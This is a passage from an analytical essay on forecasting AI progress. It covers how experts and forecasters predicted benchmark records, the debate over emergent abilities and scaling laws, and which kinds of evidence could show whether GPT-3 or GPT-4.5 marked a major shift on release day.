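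Steinhardt had also written down why he expected the scores to rise, so readers can check his reasoning. He correctly predicted that MMLU would improve mainly because of larger general models. On MATH he named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that the next, larger models would also train on more data. Two good forecasts don't prove much, but they suggest that experts do better when they write down numbers and reasons than when they rely on a general impression of how hard a test is.

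### Anchored to the current record

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for a much larger set of forecasts on Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts taken together leaned neither too high nor too low.

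Of the 69 questions, 32 were about benchmarks. Fifteen of those 32 results fell in the top quarter of the predicted range, compared with the eight or so expected if the forecasts had been well calibrated. The questions weren't independent, because one new paper could settle several of them, but the imbalance is still large.

Forecasters were asked to predict the record for 14 June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. The question closed four months earlier. They were so sure that nothing would change that the middle half of their forecast ran only from 57.3 to 57.6 points. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record, and the result was 58.7. This small improvement fitted the trend of earlier years. On other image tests too, the forecast seemed to drift towards the current record as months passed without a new one.

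A simple model shows why six months without a new record is not good evidence that progress has stopped and the current record will stand. Suppose new records on a test arrive at random, once every four months on average. The chance that the current record survives another *t* months is then *e*<sup>−*t*/4</sup>, which is 37 per cent for four months and 5 per cent for a year. These figures are the same whether the current record was set yesterday or six months ago.

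Some benchmark records have stopped rising when forecasters expected further gains. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94 per cent in both June 2021 and February 2023, though forecasters had expected about 91.9 by the later date. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database commands, they expected 91.6 per cent, but the record stayed at 87.8. Both scores were already high, and researchers may have lost interest in these tests. A long period without a new record may therefore mean that models have stopped improving or that researchers have stopped trying to beat it, and the record alone doesn't show which.

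The forecasts of computing power and papers, by contrast, were too high. Metaculus forecasters expected about 21,100 new papers on language processing in two years, but only 17,200 appeared, apparently because the forecasters assumed that exponential growth would continue. One of their largest errors was in forecasting the value for money of graphics cards, whose prices rose sharply during the 2021 shortage. Prieto doubts that some of these quantities are very informative about AI. Many of the world's top supercomputers, for example, mostly run scientific simulations. The tournament is therefore better evidence that people underestimated benchmark progress than that they overestimated AI's wider effects.

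### Experts and superforecasters

Steinhardt's experience raised the possibility that the main problem was a lack of knowledge about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, with 169 participants who were either experts or superforecasters, people who have consistently done well at predicting events in general. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on AI and other subjects that had resolved by mid-2025, and reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

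Both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuaLITY. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters saw only a one-in-twenty chance of a score above 55 per cent on MATH in 2024, but the record had reached 69.6 per cent by June 2023. The experts' forecasts were higher, perhaps because more of them had heard about Minerva in time. If so, their advantage came more from following the news than from understanding where progress comes from.

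A newer panel of experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a record of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, about five years earlier than expected. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores may be lower, but this result already counts under the question's rules.

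The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) described a new round in which the panel also predicted near-term progress on METR's time horizon. Once the results are known, they will show whether the experts have adjusted.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, who predicted five benchmark records for the end of 2025 and several measures of AI's effects outside the laboratory. Because it covered both, it is the most useful survey for separating the speed of benchmark progress from its practical effects. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were therefore much more excited, and more worried, about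 AI than the general public. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Question | Figure given at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
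| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

A score of 0 on RE-Bench means no improvement on the starting program, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. The forecast of 1.1 was almost exactly right, but the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of its strongest rivals.

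The FrontierMath forecast looks just as good, but many respondents answered after seeing most of the rise in scores. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of around 24 per cent, up from the previous record of 2 per cent. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) compares answers from before and after the announcement. The median of the earlier answers, a forecast for the end of 2025, was already too low by the end of 2024. The final median of 40 per cent combines the earlier and later answers.

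Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on it, and others did not extend the existing trend, saying only that the tasks were hard. The survey materials also gave an outdated record of 35 per cent, when a US government institute had already measured 45 per cent for o1. That probably lowered some forecasts, but it can't explain a 20-point miss. Chance can't explain it either, since the top-scoring model solved 32 of 39 tasks, which implies a standard error of about 6 points.

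SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in the survey where the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions were the cause, because it believed only 5 to 10 per cent of them were faulty. OpenAI's later audit found serious defects in enough problems that a perfect programmer without inside knowledge would score only about 84 per cent. If so, respondents who predicted 88 per cent overestimated both the models' performance and the highest score attainable without inside knowledge.

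The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because of another outdated number. The $4.7 billion baseline was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the lower baseline, and the same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so the outdated baseline and the underestimate of growth contributed roughly equally to the error.

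Respondents were fairly accurate about most of the benchmarks but less accurate about AI's effect on the world. They underestimated revenue and expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

Respondents also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" in 2025. Epoch AI counts this as having happened and says that forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. But OpenAI changed its rating system in April, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would not be able to answer the question clearly. Even if it did happen, this one case is weak evidence of poor judgment, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often.

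Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third among the 421 respondents with answers she submitted on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. She writes in a review on Planned Obsolescence that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to reach about $17 billion. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual complaint that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

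### High scores that didn't save time

Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because customers also pay for tools they are only trying out. A more direct test is to give people AI for their ordinary work and see what changes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR did this with 16 programmers working on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI for each one.

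The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been about 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. The tools included some of the leading programming models of the time, so high benchmark scores were a poor guide to how much AI would help these programmers, as were their own impressions.

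This result can't be assumed to hold for all programmers or for later tools. The study had few participants, and they knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the results suggested a speed-up. But by then many developers were leaving out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, so METR thought the new estimate was unreliable. AI may well have helped most on those tasks.

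Tests differ from real work partly because of how they are designed. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A program can therefore do well on RE-Bench without being able to automate a researcher's job.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons for caution. In a study of 304 difficult medical cases, a system tested by researchers with ties to Microsoft diagnosed at least 80 per cent correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists and weren't allowed to use a search engine or ask a colleague. Their test score is a poor guide to how they would do in a clinic, so the 60-point gap is a poor estimate of what the system would add there.

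GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer to ordinary jobs. Professionals compared work by models and human experts without knowing which was which, and rated the best 2025 model as good as or better than the expert in just under half the cases. People often claim that models do these tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper. Margondai and colleagues object that this counts only the time and money spent running the model. Somebody still has to explain the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work. If explaining and checking take an hour, a two-hour task can't be done more than twice as fast, even if the model finishes instantly.

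People may also use good advice badly. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments as evidence that a person working with an AI system often does worse than the better of the two would do alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems, so the result may not apply to current models. The review still shows that a forecaster has to estimate a system's accuracy and the benefit of using it separately.

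Experts don't agree on how to make this second estimate. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI systems got certain results in tests of their ability to do AI research. Some people think such results would point to an enormous acceleration of progress, while others doubt it. The survey found significant disagreement about what the same results would imply.

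Epoch AI makes the same point about predictions of when AI will outperform people at every task. Someone could expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is decades away, because the scores leave out most of what a job involves. Epoch AI sees this as a major difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a much slower timetable. In the AI Digest survey, people who thought human-level AI was a long way off predicted slower progress on benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, but the two groups' forecasts turned out about equally accurate.

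According to Sarma and colleagues, a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Some delay between ability and use would make sense, because businesses take time to change and some customers prefer to deal with people. But a 69-year gap suggests that the answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question.

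### Accurate forecasts of the wrong thing

There is less direct evidence about errors of direction, because contest organisers can ask only about changes they have already thought of. The best evidence comes from two surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, that asked experts when AI would reach particular milestones. Planned Obsolescence describes the experts in the 2016 survey as reasonably well calibrated overall, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming advanced faster. For instance, they expected AI to write simple Python sorting programs in about 2026, and it did so in 2021.

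In the second survey, in mid-2022, experts predicted that it would take years for AI to write a good high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. Within months, according to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both. The experts were wrong partly because they underestimated the speed of progress, but their errors also show that general experience of the field didn't tell them which abilities would improve next.

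In February 2021, forecasters on Metaculus predicted that the record on SuperGLUE, the set of language tests on which GPT-3 had done poorly, would be 90.4 per cent in June, and it was. They correctly predicted the speed of progress on that test, but their forecast did not indicate that people would soon be using one general model for thousands of tasks by writing to it in ordinary language.

In early 2020, fine-tuned models held nearly all the records on language tests, and their scores were rising. A forecaster who followed only the records would naturally have expected the models to improve until they reached the ceiling, and a company with a new task to collect labelled examples and fine-tune a model for it. This forecast is a reconstruction made with hindsight, not one that anybody registered. The models did improve as expected, but the forecast would have led the company to invest in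 a method that was about to lose much of its importance.

This forecaster would have done better with a test that suited the new kind of model. MMLU, released in September 2020, covers so many subjects that training a specialist model for each would be impractical. Its questions have four options, and most models scored near the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while GPT-3 scored 44. That was poor by human standards, but it showed a difference between GPT-3 and its rivals that the SuperGLUE record didn't.

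Suppose that by mid-2024 a forecaster who tracked only pre-training scale had estimated how a model trained with ten times GPT-4's computation would score. The estimate might have been about right, since GPT-4.5 later scored close to the trend. But when GPT-4.5 came out, the much smaller o3-mini already scored 50 points higher on the AIME mathematics problems. An accurate forecast for the largest model would therefore have been far too low as a forecast of the record.

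In late 2024, many people were asking whether AI had hit a wall. Those who looked only at pre-training had some reason to think so, but the next big improvement came from reasoning models, and OpenAI had already released its first ones in September. Respondents to the AI Digest survey presumably knew about these models too, but they still underestimated how fast progress would be, and their forecasts for FrontierMath before o3 were much too low.

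"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark in 2021, made a similar mistake. It reported that larger models did only slightly better, and concluded that "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale" to make substantial progress. Minerva soon made that progress. It was very large, but it also had extra training on mathematical text and worked through problems step by step. The paper was therefore broadly right about what progress would require, but did not anticipate how soon someone would combine these methods with scale.

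### Old failures and current limits

Low scores can mislead forecasters too, especially when they come from systems that are no longer the best. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the language researcher Samuel Bowman argued that many of his colleagues, reacting against hype, had begun to exaggerate how badly language systems failed. He said they would find an error in a weak or outdated system and write as if the whole technology had that limitation.

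One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage made reading systems give wrong answers. The study was sound, but researchers were still citing it years later as evidence of what current systems couldn't do, without mentioning that newer ones handled such passages much better. Bowman worried that such claims would damage researchers' credibility when they warned about real harms, and would leave people less prepared for more capable systems.

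His warning applies to some of the evidence that Margondai and colleagues cite, though they are careful about other weaknesses of benchmarks. To show that people are much better at unfamiliar puzzles, they cite AI scores below 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at its release in 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, in the standard harness. They also cite a 2023 paper in which GPT-4 scored 15 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions that are easy for people, though they mention that later systems did far better. They acknowledge that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

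Their RE-Bench figures became outdated even sooner. AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. This is good evidence that agents had trouble using extra time, but a forecaster who treated that as a lasting limit would have been wrong within months. By May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had reported that o4-mini passed the median human score with a total budget of 32 hours, at least on the five tasks METR had tested.

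Forecasts should still take failures into account. In a 2026 review cited by Margondai and colleagues, robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, and language models' progress in mathematics is no reason to expect those robots to clean a house. But a failure is evidence only about the system tested, at the time of the test. Predicting what AI won't be able to do next year also requires knowing whether newer systems fail less often.

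### Trends against intuition

Despite these errors, there is a good case for extrapolating benchmark trends, because the usual alternative, intuition, has often done worse. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do. The Hypermind forecasters predicted faster progress than Steinhardt expected, and he believed he was more optimistic than most researchers in his field. On COCO and several other image tests, extending the trend of the previous few years would have been more accurate than the crowd's forecast that the record would hardly move.

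Sarma and colleagues add that similar methods have worked reasonably well for other technologies, such as computer chips, and that scaling laws have held over large increases in computation. They mainly object that a trend line can't predict a sudden breakthrough or a plateau. SQuAD 2.0 is an example of a plateau, and MATH is a clear example of a breakthrough, because no reasonable line through the MATH scores published before June 2022 would have reached 50 per cent that month.

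Looking at how other benchmarks behaved when they were new can help forecasters. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 7.3 per cent to 49 per cent within a year of its release. A forecaster who considered that case might have given a similar jump on MATH a 5 or 10 per cent chance instead of almost none. The forecaster would have been much less wrong, even though the central forecast would still have missed.

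*2025 in AI predictions* checked public claims about what AI would achieve by 2025 and concluded that most had overestimated its abilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the contest results. People who expect little to happen rarely make dramatic claims about the near future, so enthusiasts are overrepresented among predictions that have already come due. In a contest, people who expect slow progress answer the same question as everyone else.

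Cotra's forecasts for 2026 combined trends with judgment. The top score on Epoch AI's index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted that it would reach 169 by the end of 2026. She also listed tasks that she was about 80 per cent confident AI would learn to do that year. One was to solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which no model had done in 2025. Several AI systems did so in July 2026, when they got perfect scores.

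Her forecast for METR's time horizon may be impossible to check. In January 2026, when the longest published horizon was just under five hours, she predicted it would reach 24 hours by December. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the existing tasks could measure.

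## What evidence could reveal a major shift in a model without records?

Benchmark forecasts and general indexes can miss a major shift, so people who suspect that a low-ranking model matters need other evidence. They can compare it with smaller versions of itself, look for abilities those versions lack, compare it with rivals given the same preparation, try it on tasks that nobody could have prepared it for, and watch what people do with it.

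### Smaller models of the same recipe

Developers can compare the largest model's loss with a scaling curve fitted to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way. If the loss falls on the curve, the training method still benefits from more computation at that size. If it falls below the curve, something besides size has probably improved.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that such curves make large models a safer investment, because developers can estimate the fall in loss before they pay for training. They add that particular abilities are much harder to predict, just as a single day's weather is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of all the text a model predicts, so its score can change quickly while the average loss falls smoothly. In one series of Google models, the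 share of generated programs that solved the problem hardly rose while the models grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6 to 13 per cent when they doubled in size.

A loss on the curve is therefore evidence that the method is working, but it is little evidence of what the model can do unless loss also predicts task scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that loss can predict them. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

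This agreement between loss and benchmark scores is weaker when other things vary. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them. On the rest, scores were noisy, jumped, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss fell. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On CoQA, which tests conversation about a passage, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that training data has the largest effect on how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of two companies' models is more capable just by comparing their losses.

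Researchers at Apple got a more encouraging result by leaving out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from training computation with the formula

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*<sup>α</sup>,

where *Q* is accuracy after an adjustment for guessing, *C* is computation, and *A* and α are fitted separately for each test. If α is 0.2, for example, a model that scores 50 per cent should score about 65 per cent with ten times the computation and 76 per cent with a hundred times. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems.

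The two results conflict less than they seem to. For these predictions, Krajewski's team kept the mix of training text and the number of tokens per parameter fixed, which removes much of the variation that Lourie's team found. Their fit also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance, so the study doesn't show that it's possible to predict when a model will start to succeed at a task it can't yet do. The 6.7-fold step their predictions covered is also smaller than the estimated tenfold step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that a fixed S-shaped curve drawn through the average loss is too rigid to predict many different tasks. It proposes a neural network that learns from the losses on individual tokens and from the model's earlier scores.

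Even a perfect curve describes only models trained in the same way. Du and colleagues point out that a version of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, with less computation, because it had more training text and better filtering. Anyone who had treated GPT-3's curve as the limit for models of that size would have badly underestimated them.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

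Comparing models of different sizes within a series can also reveal abilities that only the largest ones have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." Scores stay near chance until the models reach some size, then rise well above chance. On MMLU, for example, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, little better than guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

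GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, a test of word meaning, and its makers blamed the fact that it read only from left to right. Google's PaLM also read only from left to right, but according to Wei and colleagues, its score jumped above chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. A model's low score on a task may therefore not mean that a larger model of much the same design would also fail.

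In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns a point only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

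| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

A model's accuracy on each step can improve gradually while its score on ten-step questions jumps from poor to fairly good. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. A model with 60 per cent accuracy on each step would get all ten steps right on only 0.6 per cent of questions, so it would score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time. Multiple-choice tests can also hide gradual improvement. A model can raise the probability of the right option from 10 to 24 per cent and get no credit, because another option is still at 26.

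We can apply the same arithmetic to GPT-3's sudden success at three-digit addition. Ganguli and colleagues report that models below 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, accuracy per digit rose from at most about 22 per cent in those models to 43 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 93 per cent at 175 billion. This is a rough estimate, because some answers have four digits and GPT-3 doesn't write numbers one digit at a time. But it suggests that the improvement was large, though less sudden than the scoring made it look.

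Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models from the GPT-3 family. When they kept the models' answers to arithmetic problems but counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more problems, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Of the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, over 92 per cent occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks just by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

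Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers improved at sizes where accuracy was still near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because it didn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rose above chance.

Partial credit can also mislead. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. This is a small mistake if you count wrong tokens, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also criticize Schaeffer and colleagues for plotting some results on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look gradual.

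Later experiments found jumps that remained when the scoring rule changed. On MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of Chinese exams, Du and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to the right option. Like accuracy, this probability stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. Berti and colleagues describe another case, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. The models memorised almost none of the biographies until their share of the text passed a certain level, when memorisation jumped. The jump appeared in the loss as well.

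Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance explains part of the disagreement. Training starts from random weights, and researchers usually train only one model at each size. Zhao's team trained small networks hundreds of times on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into successes and failures, with few in between. The share of successes rose gradually as the networks grew, but training one network per size could show either a jump or a steady rise, depending on luck.

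The researchers found a similar split in real language models. To avoid full training runs, they reset the last layers of two small models and retrained each one 80 times on news mixed with MMLU questions. With 10 per cent MMLU questions in the mix, the smaller model's runs formed two groups, and the split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. However, the failing group mostly hadn't learned to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, so this is better evidence that models can suddenly learn a format than that they can suddenly gain knowledge.

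Sun and Wang pooled more than 5,700 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. But pooling models with different designs and training text would blur a jump that happened at a different size in each model family.

Researchers now agree that scoring rules create some of the sudden jumps and exaggerate others, but don't explain them all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reaches the same conclusion and adds that researchers still can't say which jumps reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms. A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still be important. A calculation with nine of its ten steps right is usually useless, so a rise from 11 to 60 per cent in fully correct answers may make a model useful for the first time. Accuracy on the separate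 steps is more useful for prediction, since it can show that the rise is coming while fully correct answers are still rare.

### Equal preparation

Comparing models fairly means giving them the same examples, tools, computation and effort in finding good prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 30 without reasoning training and 75 with it, while a large one scores 45 and 85. A tester who compares the large model without this training to the small one with it will find the large model 30 points behind. With equal training, the large model is ahead by 15 points if neither has reasoning training and by 10 if both do. GPT-4.5 was the large model without reasoning training and o3-mini the small one with it, but OpenAI never published a score for GPT-4.5 with reasoning training.

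Testers could prepare models equally by giving them all the same prompt or by finding the best prompt for each, and the choice can change the result. Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model how to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues review, it beat ordinary prompting on mathematics problems only for models with around 100 billion parameters or more. In another experiment they review, fine-tuning on written instructions improved a 68-billion-parameter model but worsened models with 8 billion or fewer. Using a plain prompt for every model would miss part of the large model's advantage, but using chain-of-thought throughout could put the small models at a disadvantage. It is better to spend the same effort on each model, report its best result, and describe that effort.

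Testing models with equal effort still can't reveal abilities that nobody knows how to bring out. The research on chain-of-thought prompting that Wei and colleagues cite dates from 2021 and 2022, so even a very fair tester in May 2020 would probably not have used the technique on GPT-3. A low score after equal effort is stronger evidence than a low score from one careless prompt, but it remains provisional for a new kind of model. Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically, so testers should try several wordings before they compare models.

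The models being compared also need to be trained with equal care. Developers choose many settings before a run, such as how much the model's weights change after each batch of text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of these settings on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They could see no scaling law with four combinations per size. The law was visible with 64 and accurate with 256.

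Small models were more sensitive to bad settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A team that tries four random combinations has a 28 per cent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger. Careless tuning tends to hurt small models more, which can make a method seem to gain more from size than it does. This is a serious risk when the argument for a model is that its steep scaling curve might later cross a rival's.

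### Tasks chosen beforehand

Developers can prepare a model for a well-known benchmark, and its admirers can search afterwards for tasks it happens to do well on. To guard against both, a tester can write new tasks, fix the scoring rule, and record what results would be surprising, all before getting access to the model. The tester then runs the tasks on the new model and its predecessors and publishes all the results, including the unremarkable ones.

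Choosing tests after seeing the results is a problem with a collection as large as BIG-Bench. If each of 200 tests has a 5 per cent chance of making an unimproved model look clearly better, the model will look clearly better on ten of them on average.

Choosing tasks because a particular model fails them makes other models look better by comparison, as with Humanity's Last Exam. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, uses questions picked because they were hard for GPT-3 models. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, while the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

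A list of tasks that all current models fail is much more useful, if someone makes it before the next model arrives. Wei and colleagues identify dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM performed at chance, and consider these the best places to look for new abilities. Testers can also borrow a task from another field. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models as recommendation systems, which companies normally build as specialized programs. Larger models did better, even though they had almost no training data for the task. A leaderboard for recommendation systems might never show that improvement, because a general model could improve for years before it beat the specialized programs.

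Tests of rapid learning are especially good at revealing breadth. A tester invents a rule, such as a code that swaps letters according to a random table, and measures a model's accuracy after one, five and 25 examples. If larger models need fewer examples, they are probably getting better at learning new tasks as well as storing more facts. The scrambled-word puzzles used to test GPT-3 were close to this. If the tester draws a new random rule for each trial, the answer can't have been in the training text, although similar codes may have been.

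Private tests have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, so they have to trust the tester's scoring, and the developer can see the questions if the test runs on its servers. A tester can also choose tasks so hard that every model scores zero. New tests, like old ones, cover only what their authors thought of.

### Samples, trials and ordinary use

Gwern urges anyone interested in GPT-3 to read samples of its writing, because the paper and its benchmark graphs don't convey how many different things it can do. This advice makes sense because, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, people can type anything into a language model, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it. They mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them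 access to most of what GPT-3 could do.

Kearns, however, describes judging a model by asking it a few questions of one's own as "neither very scalable nor scientific." One problem is that people may show only the best results. If a model writes a good poem once in 20 attempts on average, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one to show to friends. That poem shows that the model can write a good poem, but not that it usually does. Random samples, which OpenAI published for GPT-3, are better evidence than hand-picked ones.

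People also misjudge how much a model helps them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment did. Small differences in quality are very hard to notice. If people prefer one model's answers on 57 per cent of prompts, a tester needs about 400 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the preference isn't luck, whereas Karpathy's public poll on GPT-4.5 used five.

Gwern's method worked for GPT-3, but admirers of GPT-4.5 also relied on impressions, and a strong impression alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. It is better evidence when the reader can name an ability, and other people can reproduce it and prefer the result in a blind comparison. Gwern's advice therefore helps in finding what to test, but it is a poor way to judge how much has changed.

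Trials with experts are slower but much more convincing. Lawyers or biologists could bring their own tasks, and a researcher could randomly assign each task to be done with the new model, an older model, or no AI. Independent judges would then grade the work without knowing how it was done. Such a trial can include work that no benchmark covers, and it measures the time people spend checking the model's mistakes. But it can underestimate a new model if the experts haven't yet learned to use it, and a better model may be available by the time the results come out.

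Adoption shows what people do with a model outside research studies. If they keep paying to use it for work that no test covers, it probably has some value that the tests don't measure. But adoption also depends on advertising, access and price, and price was a particular problem for GPT-4.5. Adoption also takes time to measure, so it is little help on release day.

### The two models on release day

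The table applies these five kinds of evidence to GPT-3 as of 28 May 2020 and GPT-4.5 as of 27 February 2025. It leaves out anything learned later, including what outside users did with GPT-3 and OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4.5. Several gaps for GPT-4.5 reflect how little OpenAI published about how it built the model. These gaps aren't evidence for or against a major shift.

| Evidence | GPT-3 | GPT-4.5 |
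|---|---|---|
| Smaller models of the same recipe | Eight sizes; loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in computation | Cannot be filled: no smaller versions, and no published size or loss |
| Abilities that appear suddenly | Three-digit addition rose from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 80.2% at 175 billion, with all-or-nothing scoring and no size in between | Cannot be filled: no series of sizes to compare |
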